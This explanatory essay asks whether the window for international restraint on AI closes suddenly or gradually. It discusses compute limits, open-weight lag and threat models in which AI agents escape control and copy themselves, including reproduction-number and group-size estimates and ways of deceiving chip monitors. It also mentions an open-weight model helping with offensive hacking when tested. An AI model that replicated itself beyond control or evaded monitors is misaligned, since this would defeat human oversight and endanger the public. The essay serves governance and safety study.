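# Does the window for AI coordination close suddenly or gradually, and can a crisis reopen it?

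## What is an AI coordination window, and what would count as its closing?

An AI coordination window is the period in which the main actors in artificial intelligence could still agree on limits to the technology and enforce them. These actors are the few companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the governments that can license, inspect or stop companies on their territory. The United States and China matter most because most cutting-edge AI development takes place there. Whether the window is open depends partly on politics and partly on technical facts, such as how many chips it takes to build a dangerous system and who owns those chips.

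A modern AI model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to input. Developers set these numbers through training, an automated process that repeatedly adjusts them using huge amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Both require computing power, known as compute, but training requires far more. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

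Most plans for limiting AI target training because a site with tens of thousands of chips is much harder to hide than the handful needed to run a model. A model's weights are a computer file, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight. Others guard their weights as trade secrets.

### Why one party cannot hold back alone

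If a government decides that the next generation of models is too dangerous to build and stops its own companies from building them, it alone loses income and perhaps military advantage, and the danger still arrives once a rival builds the same thing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. (Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.) If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

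These are rough figures from 2025, and nobody knows how far the most advanced AI of that year was from superintelligence. But the difficulty of coordinating does not depend on them. Every actor may prefer everyone stopping to everyone racing, and still race because stopping alone looks worse than either. Scher and colleagues give the example of Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, and who has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would continue without him.

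A promise to stop together solves this only if each party has a means of checking on the others, which is called verification. Without it, a government that keeps its promise can't know whether any others are keeping theirs, and breaking the promise carries little risk.

### A restraint regime to measure against

"Closing" has to mean losing something specific, or every piece of bad news about AI would count as the window closing a little further. This discussion therefore measures closing against one restraint regime, meaning an agreed and verified set of limits on developing or using advanced AI. The regime is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, also treats this regime as what governments stand to lose.

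The draft's central provision limits the compute anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer). It prohibits any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the "Strict Threshold". Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the ban would have covered both. Scher and colleagues do not claim to know that this is the right limit. Nobody knows at what scale training produces dangerous abilities, so they chose a low number and left negotiators free to change it.

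The effectiveness of a ceiling on training depends on control of the chips, so the draft prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) outside monitored data centres. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Each performs at best about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. Running at half that rate, 16 would need about two years to reach the Strict Threshold. But a hundred such clusters would get there in about a week if their owners found a way to make them work as one machine. The regime therefore has to guard against linked clusters as much as against secret warehouses.

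Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, inspections of suspect sites and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because very few factories make them. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to monitored data centres. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might show whether a chip is training a new model or only running an old one. The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute ceiling ineffective. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, and each would also verify the other's compliance by its own means. The coalition would use export controls, then sanctions, against those who refuse to join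 or who cheat, and would disrupt their projects if necessary.

People could go on using existing models, on the assumption that none of them is what Barnett calls "catastrophically dangerous". He applies the term to any model that can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build one that can, and to any model that someone could modify to do either. Once such a model exists, a ceiling on training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to monitor inference, even on the small clusters that the regime otherwise leaves alone, and Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult.

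Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. In 2025 they believed it would be technically sufficient if states put it in place immediately, but conceded that the political will to do so did not exist.

That concession does not mean the window was already shut. Barnett's test is whether major governments could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks, even if they don't currently want to. A government that only wanted to slow development, or to require certain safety techniques during training, would need most of the same systems for monitoring chips as one that wanted a complete halt. Barnett grants that the test is a poor fit for lighter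 approaches. Rules that rely on legal liability, or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks, require much less assurance, and some of them could survive developments that would make the compute regime unworkable.

### When is it too late?

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date that matters is the day people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Forecasts of AI takeover usually focus on when AI systems will hold power, but this loss of influence could come years before any AI controls anything. Kokotajlo had career planning in mind, since someone who spends years on a qualification in order to reduce the risk needs to know whether they will still be able to do so when they finish.

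He gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, rivals are about to build and release their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. The conquest might still take years, but nothing can now prevent it. In the second, weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, and its use has made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously. The last two are plainly failures of coordination, since the technology needed for a restraint regime might still be in place.

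Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might decline over several years rather than vanish in one day, and that the decline might have already begun. He mentioned this near the end, as a possibility to keep in mind, and was later criticized for placing it there.

During LessWrong's review of posts published on the forum in 2020, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post accepted its practical advice but disputed the concept of a point of no return, arguing that such a point exists only relative to a set of interventions. The commenter's example is a one-kilogram ball in free fall. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. Suppose a net can hold anything with a momentum of up to *X* kilogram-metres per second. (The comment refers to force, but momentum is the correct quantity for this calculation.) The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of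 speed every second, so after *t* seconds its momentum is 9.8*t*, and the net fails once *t* exceeds *X*/9.8. A net rated at 19.6 allows two seconds, and one twice as strong allows four. Because the deadline depends on the net, it would be odd to treat it as a fact about the ball and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

Kokotajlo agreed and said the post had always defined the point relative to a "we", a group of people with some influence now, which could shrink drastically. The commenter then made a stronger claim, that real influence is too complicated to have any usefully identifiable point of no return. On this view, people have been losing bits of influence over the outcome for a very long time. They lost some when OpenAI was founded, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on making machines safe. Kokotajlo answered that he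 measured loss from the present, so a group reaches its point of no return when it loses most of the influence it has now, however much it had five years ago.

Each of them seems partly right. A date for the point of no return is uninformative unless we know for whom and with what means. But someone deciding what to do next can't change past losses, so it makes sense to measure from the present. The exchange could not settle whether the remaining influence will disappear all at once or gradually, which is an empirical question. Kokotajlo returned to the subject in September 2022 with a post called *Replacement for PONR concept* (PONR is short for point of no return), and the title suggests that he had come to want a different concept.

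He has not concluded that the moment has passed. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that in July 2026 proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Lawfare describes the plan, which he co-wrote, as a policy pathway and notes that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

A point of no return is the moment after which a named group, with the means it has, can no longer bring about a given outcome. Anyone using the term has to specify the group, the means and the outcome. For the coordination window, the group is the governments of the United States and China, with the states they can bring along, and the outcome is a regime like the one above, in force and holding. The means are whatever those governments are prepared to use. If they would threaten force against a secret data centre, they have stronger means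 of enforcement than if they stop at sanctions, so their window stays open longer. The alternative is gradual erosion, in which coordination keeps getting less likely to succeed, or keeps requiring greater sacrifices, with no single decisive event.

### Hard and soft points of no return

In 2025 a distinction between "hard" and "soft" points of no return entered the same online debate. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but will not want to, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, armed forces, geopolitics or people's love lives. The case for taking the soft point seriously is that it will quite likely come first and may be about as hard to recover from as the hard one.

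When OpenAI released GPT-5 that year, it withdrew the older GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers because so many of them were fond of it. This involved one company and one product, with no danger at stake, so it proves little about what a government could do in an emergency. But it does show that people can object to a system's removal for reasons unrelated to its economic usefulness.

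Political will comes and goes, so it is hard to see why a lack of it should make the soft point a point of no return. Governments that do not want to restrain AI this year may want to after an election, a wave of job losses or a disaster. The defence is that the soft point means something stronger. Institutions could become so dependent on AI, or so captive to those who profit from it, that nobody with an independent will to govern is left. That would be a point of no return under the definition above, since the group would have lost the means to act as well as the will. But this is a much bigger claim, and it needs evidence about capture. Evidence of reluctance is not enough, because a government that can still change its mind may look just as reluctant as one that no longer can.

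### How fast it closes, and whether anyone can reopen it

The dispute over the soft point is about reversibility, whereas Kokotajlo's critic was mostly talking about speed. A window that closes suddenly need not stay shut, and one that closes slowly need not be easy to reopen, though writers on the subject often assume otherwise. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Governments could reverse it | Reversal is close to impossible |
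|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A government expels foreign inspectors after a diplomatic rupture. A later government can readmit them. | A developer publishes the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, and thousands of people download them. |
| **Gradual** | AI companies gain political influence year by year, until legislators or voters cut it back. | Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. |

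The columns follow Barnett, who rates company influence and refusal of verification as reversible, and the release of dangerous models and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He does not rate speed, so the rows are inferred from the kind of event. The bottom right cell is the difficult one for policy, because the change is almost impossible to reverse and happens too gradually for people to notice it on any particular day.

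In cases that fall between the two columns, reversal is possible but far harder than prevention would have been. These cases show hysteresis, meaning that an effect persists after its cause is removed. If a government lets chips leave the country for five years and then bans their export, the ban does not affect the chips already in unrecorded buildings abroad, which someone still has to find.

People who hope to reopen a closed or closing window usually count on a crisis. A warning shot is an event short of global catastrophe that makes an extreme future risk salient to governments and the public. It may open a policy window, the political scientist John Kingdon's term for a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. A policy window concerns whether governments will act, whereas a coordination window concerns whether their action would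 work. For example, a disaster could make every major government eager for limits when chips had already spread too widely for any limit to hold.

### Barnett's fifteen pathways

Barnett lists fifteen developments through which governments could lose the option of restraint. He sorts them into four groups and rates how reversible each one is.

| Group | Pathway | What goes wrong | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
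| Hardware | Existing chips escape tracking | Smuggling, stockpiling and secret military sites hide too many of them | Difficult |
| Hardware | New chip production escapes tracking | Production spreads beyond the few factories that now dominate it | Difficult |
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Operators deceive the monitors, or rivals suspect that they can | Reversible |
| Training threshold | Distributed training | Developers link many small, permitted clusters into one big training run | Difficult |
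| Training threshold | Continued algorithmic progress | Dangerous models need less and less compute | Almost impossible |
| Training threshold | New paradigms and inference scaling | A new method needs far less training, or running a permitted model for longer makes it dangerous | Almost impossible |
| Training threshold | Failure of research restrictions | Researchers move to uncooperative states, or states run secret programmes | Difficult |
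| Dangerous models | Development | A dangerous model exists, and nobody can prove to rivals that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release | The weights reach the public or a thief | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Release of autonomous models | AI agents obtain compute and copy themselves without human help | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Societal dependence and public support | Economies, armies and private users come to rely on AI | Difficult |
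| Politics | AI company influence | Companies lobby against limits, perhaps with AI-made propaganda | Reversible |
| Politics | Refusal of international verification | Governments will not open sensitive sites to their rivals | Reversible |
| Politics | Lack of deterrence and enforcement | Violators expect no serious consequences | Reversible |
| Politics | Geopolitical changes | AI development spreads to more states, or the United States and China go to war | Difficult |

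That makes four reversible pathways, six that are difficult to reverse and five that are almost impossible to reverse. The last five all concern knowledge or software. Agents that copy themselves also belong in that group. They would form a self-sustaining population if they obtained resources and multiplied fast enough to persist without human support. Whether they could depends on the reproduction number *R*, the average number of lasting new copies each agent makes before someone shuts it down.

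Three of the four reversible pathways are political, and Barnett rates no political pathway as almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, a crisis that frightens governments could repair much of the political damage, for example by making inspections acceptable or enforcement credible, but it could not recall a published file.

However, Barnett also marks which pathways may cause or aggravate others, and some reversible failures may lead to irreversible ones. For example, states' refusal of verification may lead directly to the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which will still exist if those states change their minds a year later. All three hardware failures can lead to the same outcome, as can distributed training and algorithmic progress. The harm from a reversible failure therefore depends on what happens before anyone reverses it.

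Some of the ratings are debatable. Barnett writes that widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible, yet in his table he rates losing track of existing chips as only "difficult" to reverse. He may be averaging over mild and severe cases, since he thinks chips hidden in a limited number of secret facilities would be easier to recover, given enough political backing. Unlike the other ratings, the one for merely developing a dangerous model depends on whether deletion can be verified. A developer can delete a model but can't currently prove the deletion to a suspicious rival, because ordinary training scatters copies over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and this rating would have to change if someone solved it.

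The political pathways also don't quite fit Barnett's own test. The test is what governments could do if they came to see the risk as unacceptable, which seems to rule out a lack of will as an obstacle. Most of the political pathways still fit, because they describe obstacles that convinced leaders would face, such as voters who depend on AI or a rival who will not admit inspectors. Lack of enforcement fits less well, because Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits on others.

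These ratings are all the judgement of one author, who works for an institute with a declared position. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally coordinated halt on frontier AI. As a step towards it, they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt on demand. People who want that have a reason to see the option as fragile and its loss as permanent. The regime under threat and the list of threats to it also come from the same small team, so one does not corroborate the other. None of this makes the list wrong, and several entries, such as the ease of copying a file, hardly depend on anyone's view of a halt. But a different author might well have drawn the line between "difficult" and "almost impossible" elsewhere.

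Barnett says he has no clear point of no return for any of the pathways. Nobody knows how much spread of hardware would be too much, what abilities a model will have before someone trains it, or how to measure whether a given system could set off catastrophically dangerous development by itself. He expects that people may recognise a threshold only after crossing it, and he takes this as a reason to act early. Of the pathways, the release of a dangerous model's weights looks most like an event with a clear date, but on that day people might still be arguing about whether the model was dangerous enough to count.

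## Would the spread of dangerous model weights close the window at once?

The argument for a sudden closing is that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but running it takes only a few, which could be in any office or basement. The weights are also easy to carry. Barnett puts those of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable hard drive. Newer models are larger. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as belonging to the three-trillion-parameter class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, and three trillion of them take up 1.5 terabytes at four bits each, or three terabytes at eight, which would still fit on a portable drive.

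The extra size matters more to someone who wants to run the model. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, which together have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory, at 80 gigabytes each. A one-terabyte model just fits in that, but anyone running a 1.5-terabyte model would have to compress it or accept much slower operation. Capping the memory of unmonitored clusters could therefore help a regime somewhat. Barnett suggests such a cap for another purpose, to stop people from linking small clusters into one big training run. But he still thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

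Training also leaves copies behind, so a developer who deletes a dangerous model can't prove to a rival that no copy remains. Inspectors can show only that there are no copies in the places they searched. Barnett doubts that even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run would be enough proof, since the developer is better placed than any outsider to keep an unrecorded copy.

Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that it was at least somewhat enforceable, because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A state that hands over its uranium no longer has it, but a state that hands over model weights can keep a copy.

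### Held, shared and public

A restraint regime's remaining options depend on how far the weights have spread. While only the developer has them, a government knows which buildings to watch. The minimum Barnett proposes is to monitor what the developer runs and keep checking that the weights stay where they are. This could be too late if someone had already taken a copy. It also assumes that officials know the model exists, which they may not unless the law makes companies report what they train.

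Companies sometimes hold a model back. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, out of general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November 2026 the company delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. A model with many users still counts as "held" here if they reach it only through the company's servers, because they never receive the weights and the company can cut them off.

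Once a limited group has the weights, whether partners or thieves, authorities might still stop them spreading further, but would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. They might not even know that they needed to act, since a thief has every reason to keep quiet. A rival government may see little difference between this situation and one in which only the developer has the weights, because it could not verify that the developer held the only copies. Much of the damage to trust between Washington and Beijing may therefore be done as soon as training ends.

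A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses several controls over it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, lists them as detecting misuse, improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge, banning users and withdrawing the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people with the weights can often reverse that training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, called safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". Testers did not need to remove safeguards from Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor. It helped with offensive hacking without objection when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation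 (CAISI), tested it together, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Even if monitoring every small cluster proves impossible, a regime could still monitor large ones after the weights are published. Someone may need a large cluster to run thousands of copies at once or to let a model work on one problem for a very long time. The regime could also still prohibit anyone from training a stronger successor. Releasing the weights ends the chance of keeping that model out of people's hands, but the coordination window concerns the wider goal of limiting what anyone builds next.

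### How long a capability stays closed

A closed model's abilities can spread without anyone copying it, because another developer can train an equivalent model and publish the weights. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It roughly indicates how much time a government gains by guarding one company's weights while leaving everyone else free to train.

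In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. They compared models using the institute's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the average lag at three months.

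An average over many abilities is a poor guide to any one danger, so AISI's cyber tests are more useful here. AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 narrow tasks from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also ran the models through simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

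The estimate covers two models and one kind of danger. AISI treats the network simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them and they contain no active defenders. The closed models used for comparison came out before Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI does not claim to know how soon open models will make similar jumps.

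A newer figure suggests that the gap has not kept shrinking. In October 2026, Lee and Barry reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the score the best closed models had reached on the institute's cyber index six to seven months earlier. The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its authors called their data imperfect. All these estimates measure the time between releases, so they leave out any time a company spends using a model internally before selling access to it.

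About half a year is therefore a fair guess for hacking, but the figure partly reflects what a few companies choose to publish. Several of them became more cautious in 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts this with the stricter approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models. In November, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Alibaba released its flagship Qwen model without the weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world. Tencent cut hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing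 it. By then, China's commerce ministry had proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models.

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro safe to publish by removing hacking material from its training data. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a version without the precautions. Nobody has independently verified these results. Even if they are right, the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so publishing it would increase the hacking ability available to the public, though by less than without the precautions.

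These decisions are encouraging for anyone who wants a regime, because developers in both countries have now given up some openness in response to the same danger. But withholding weights works only while every developer at that level does it, and a single release permanently ends the protection. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

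### Can society adapt in time?

A model that would have been disastrous in one year may be merely troublesome two years later, if people have used the time to fix what it could attack. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, therefore proposes that society build resilience during an "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* defines as the time between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it. She was answering people who hold that dangerous abilities must never reach terrorists or criminals, which implies keeping those abilities from almost everyone. She considers her alternative more realistic and less authoritarian. AISI describes the open-weight lag in much the same way, as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

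*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that change which AI capabilities exist and how they spread from measures that take both as given and reduce the resulting harm. It calls the second kind adaptation. As advanced AI becomes cheaper to develop, relying on the first kind alone gets harder. The paper still recommends adaptation as a complement to limits on capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, likewise argues that preparation must reinforce efforts to govern the models and cannot replace them.

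If adaptation works, releasing dangerous weights closes the window less suddenly than the hardware argument suggests. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts that release is irreversible but argues that the risk depends on both the model and the world it enters, so a model held back today may become safe enough to publish later. The company has a stake in this conclusion because it releases open-weight models itself. But it acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, and that every step that gives more defenders access also gives access to more people who might misuse the models.

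In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and some commentators predicted disaster if criminals got such a model. Z.ai's publication of GLM-5.3's weights in August was close to a test of that prediction. About a month later, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos itself would have looked more like existing trouble speeding up than a sudden jump.

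A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed, which people online called "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert (2026) revisited his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted to being nervous, and he no longer thought "fine" was quite the word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A real attacker would still have had to get victims to the site, and Lambert argued that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

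This episode supports the gradual view, though less strongly than Lambert first thought. Epoch AI's measure of six or seven months, counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, gives January or February 2026. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Lambert may have been judging the effects of a weaker model than Mythos Preview. The number of disclosures also doesn't show who benefits, because it includes flaws that defenders find and repair as well as flaws that criminals find. Two months is also a short time in which to judge the effects of weights that people will have permanently.

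Adaptation also has a limit wherever attack stays easier than defence. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Hugging Face had used an open-weight model against intruders after the safeguards on closed models misclassified its investigation as an attack. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different victims, since a browser maker can send users a repair within days, whereas a hospital may depend on equipment that nobody has updated in years. Biology looks harder still, because the human immune system can't be updated like software. A six-month buffer might be enough for much of the world's software but achieve very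 little against a new pathogen.

### Do released models become obsolete?

A published model keeps the abilities it had on the day of release, while defenders move on to better models. An old release should therefore become less dangerous each year, at least where AIs compete against each other, as in hacking. Better defensive models help much less against knowledge that does not go out of date, such as instructions for making a poison.

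Old models can also improve. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai attributes the gains to post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The 50% gain comes from Z.ai's own test. Still, if a developer can make a much better model from an existing base, people who have downloaded a base model may be able to do something similar. The draft agreement would let them do small additional training runs without telling anyone, though nobody knows how much danger such a run could add.

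Released models become obsolete because the frontier advances, which is what a halt is meant to stop. Defenders would keep whatever lead the closed models had when the limits took effect, but that lead would not grow. A halt would give society more time to adapt to the models already in circulation, but deny it stronger tools that might have helped.

### One threshold or a series?

GLM-5.3, the first public model with serious hacking ability, was out by August 2026, but its release did not make coordination impossible. Governments that had hoped to keep that ability away from criminals have lost much of their chance. But the chips needed to train a much stronger model are no easier to hide than they were in July, and the release does not prevent the United States and China from agreeing to limit them. Each further danger, such as help with biological weapons, has its own threshold, lag and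 prospects for defence. Passing one threshold leaves the later ones in place, though it makes a regime more burdensome because governments must then either tolerate the harm or monitor smaller clusters.

The exception is a model that can do AI research. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes both these models and ones that cause harm directly, but they would affect the regime differently. A hacking model could be used to attack hospitals and banks, whereas a research model could undermine the limits themselves by finding ways to train dangerous systems with less compute. Simply running the model would be enough, and this could happen on clusters that no inspector visits. A ban on dangerous research also depends on few people being able to do it, so that governments can track and interview them. Publishing such a model would immediately weaken both the compute ceiling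 and the research ban, and no later agreement could recall the weights.

Even the release of a model that can do AI research might not close the window at once. The model might only make researchers slightly faster, which is very different from replacing them, and a cluster of 16 chips can run few of the experiments that AI research usually needs. No one knows how much a capable model could discover under that constraint. If it could discover a great deal, this is the one release that could close the window at once.

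## Could AI agents become a self-sustaining population, and would that end coordination?

Someone has to run a released model, on a machine that its owner can switch off. AI agents, which are models with tools that let them carry out tasks by themselves, might one day keep running without that person. Barnett believes their release would be almost impossible to reverse, but that depends on whether they could copy themselves faster than people could shut them down.

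The reproduction number *R*, a measure from epidemiology, combines both sides of that race. If an agent makes lasting copies at a rate *b* and defenders shut agents down at a rate *d*, it survives for 1/*d* on average and makes *b*/*d* copies in that time, so *R* = *b*/*d*. An agent that makes one lasting copy every two months and survives for two months has an *R* of 1, which means it just replaces itself.

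Each generation multiplies the expected number of agents by *R*, so 100 agents become an expected 100 × *R*<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* generations. A few unlucky shutdowns can still end a small population even when *R* is above 1. Suppose the number of copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of independent events with a fixed average, which here is *R*. An agent's line dies out only if the lines of all its copies do, so the probability *q* that it dies out satisfies *q* = *e*<sup>*R*(*q* − 1)</sup>.

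| *R* | Expected agents after ten generations, from 100 | Chance that one agent's line dies out | Chance that ten agents' lines all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 | Certain | Certain |
| 0.95 | 60 | Certain | Certain |
| 1.05 | 163 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 619 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 102,400 | 0.20 | Less than one in a million |

A population of agents can last once *R* rises above 1, but little else changes at that moment. Someone watching a noisy count of agents might need many generations to tell an *R* of 0.95 from one of 1.05. Growth just above the threshold is also slow. At an *R* of 1.2, 100 agents take about 50 generations to reach a million, or about a year if a generation lasts a week and two days if it lasts an hour.

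The probability of early extinction also depends on the assumptions. If agents copy themselves and defenders shut them down at constant rates, some agents leave many copies and most leave few or none. One agent's line then dies out with probability 1/*R*, which is 0.83 when *R* is 1.2, and the lines of ten agents all die out with probability 0.16 instead of 0.02.

*R* changes smoothly, and defenders can lower it. Passing the threshold of 1 does not in itself prevent them from bringing it back below 1. To lower *R* from 1.2 to 1, they have to stop one copy in six or shorten the average agent's life by a sixth. If *R* is 2, they have to stop half the copies.

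But pushing *R* below 1 may not be enough. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) analyses a company whose authorised agents copy themselves to share out work, and whose copies occasionally start running outside the permitted environment. Each escaped line dies out, but new ones keep arriving. If ten agents escape in every generation and *R* is 0.8, the number at large settles at 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. If the authorised population keeps growing and escapes grow with it, the number at large can rise without limit. Governments would then have to limit new escapes as well as track down the agents already at large.

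### When a larger group copies better

The calculation so far assumes that *R* is the same for ten agents as for ten thousand. But agents that work together may be better at getting computers, so *R* may rise with their number. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models this possibility. Ecologists call the pattern a strong Allee effect, in which a population shrinks below a critical size and grows above it.

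In their worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds in 10% of its attempts to add members, and needs to succeed in 20% for additions to match losses. Each doubling of the group removes only 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure. Even with this small gain from cooperation, additions would match losses at a critical size of 16 × (0.9/0.8)<sup>1/0.035</sup>, or about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would measure an *R* of 0.5 and might call the model safe, although a population of 500 copies of the same model would grow.

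These inputs are assumptions, and the critical size is extremely sensitive to them. Doubling the gain from cooperation, the 0.035 in the exponent, cuts the critical size to 86, while halving it raises the size to about 13,400. The model also assumes that a large group is no easier to notice than a small one and that the supply of vulnerable computers does not run short, both of which favour growth. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that existing agents are near such a threshold. They do point to a gap in testing, since OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on hacking-related tasks only for groups of at most 16.

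A critical size would make the danger more sudden, since one large escape could succeed even after a hundred small ones had failed. It would also help defenders, who would only have to reduce the population below that size for it to dwindle on its own.

### What the population would need

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began studying this possibility in 2023, when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center. The agents it tested then could complete only the easiest tasks. In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which examines how agents outside anyone's control might multiply, and found no decisive barrier to their doing so. The agents would need a model they could run, computing power, money or a way to do without it, and enough concealment or adaptability to survive attempts to shut them down.

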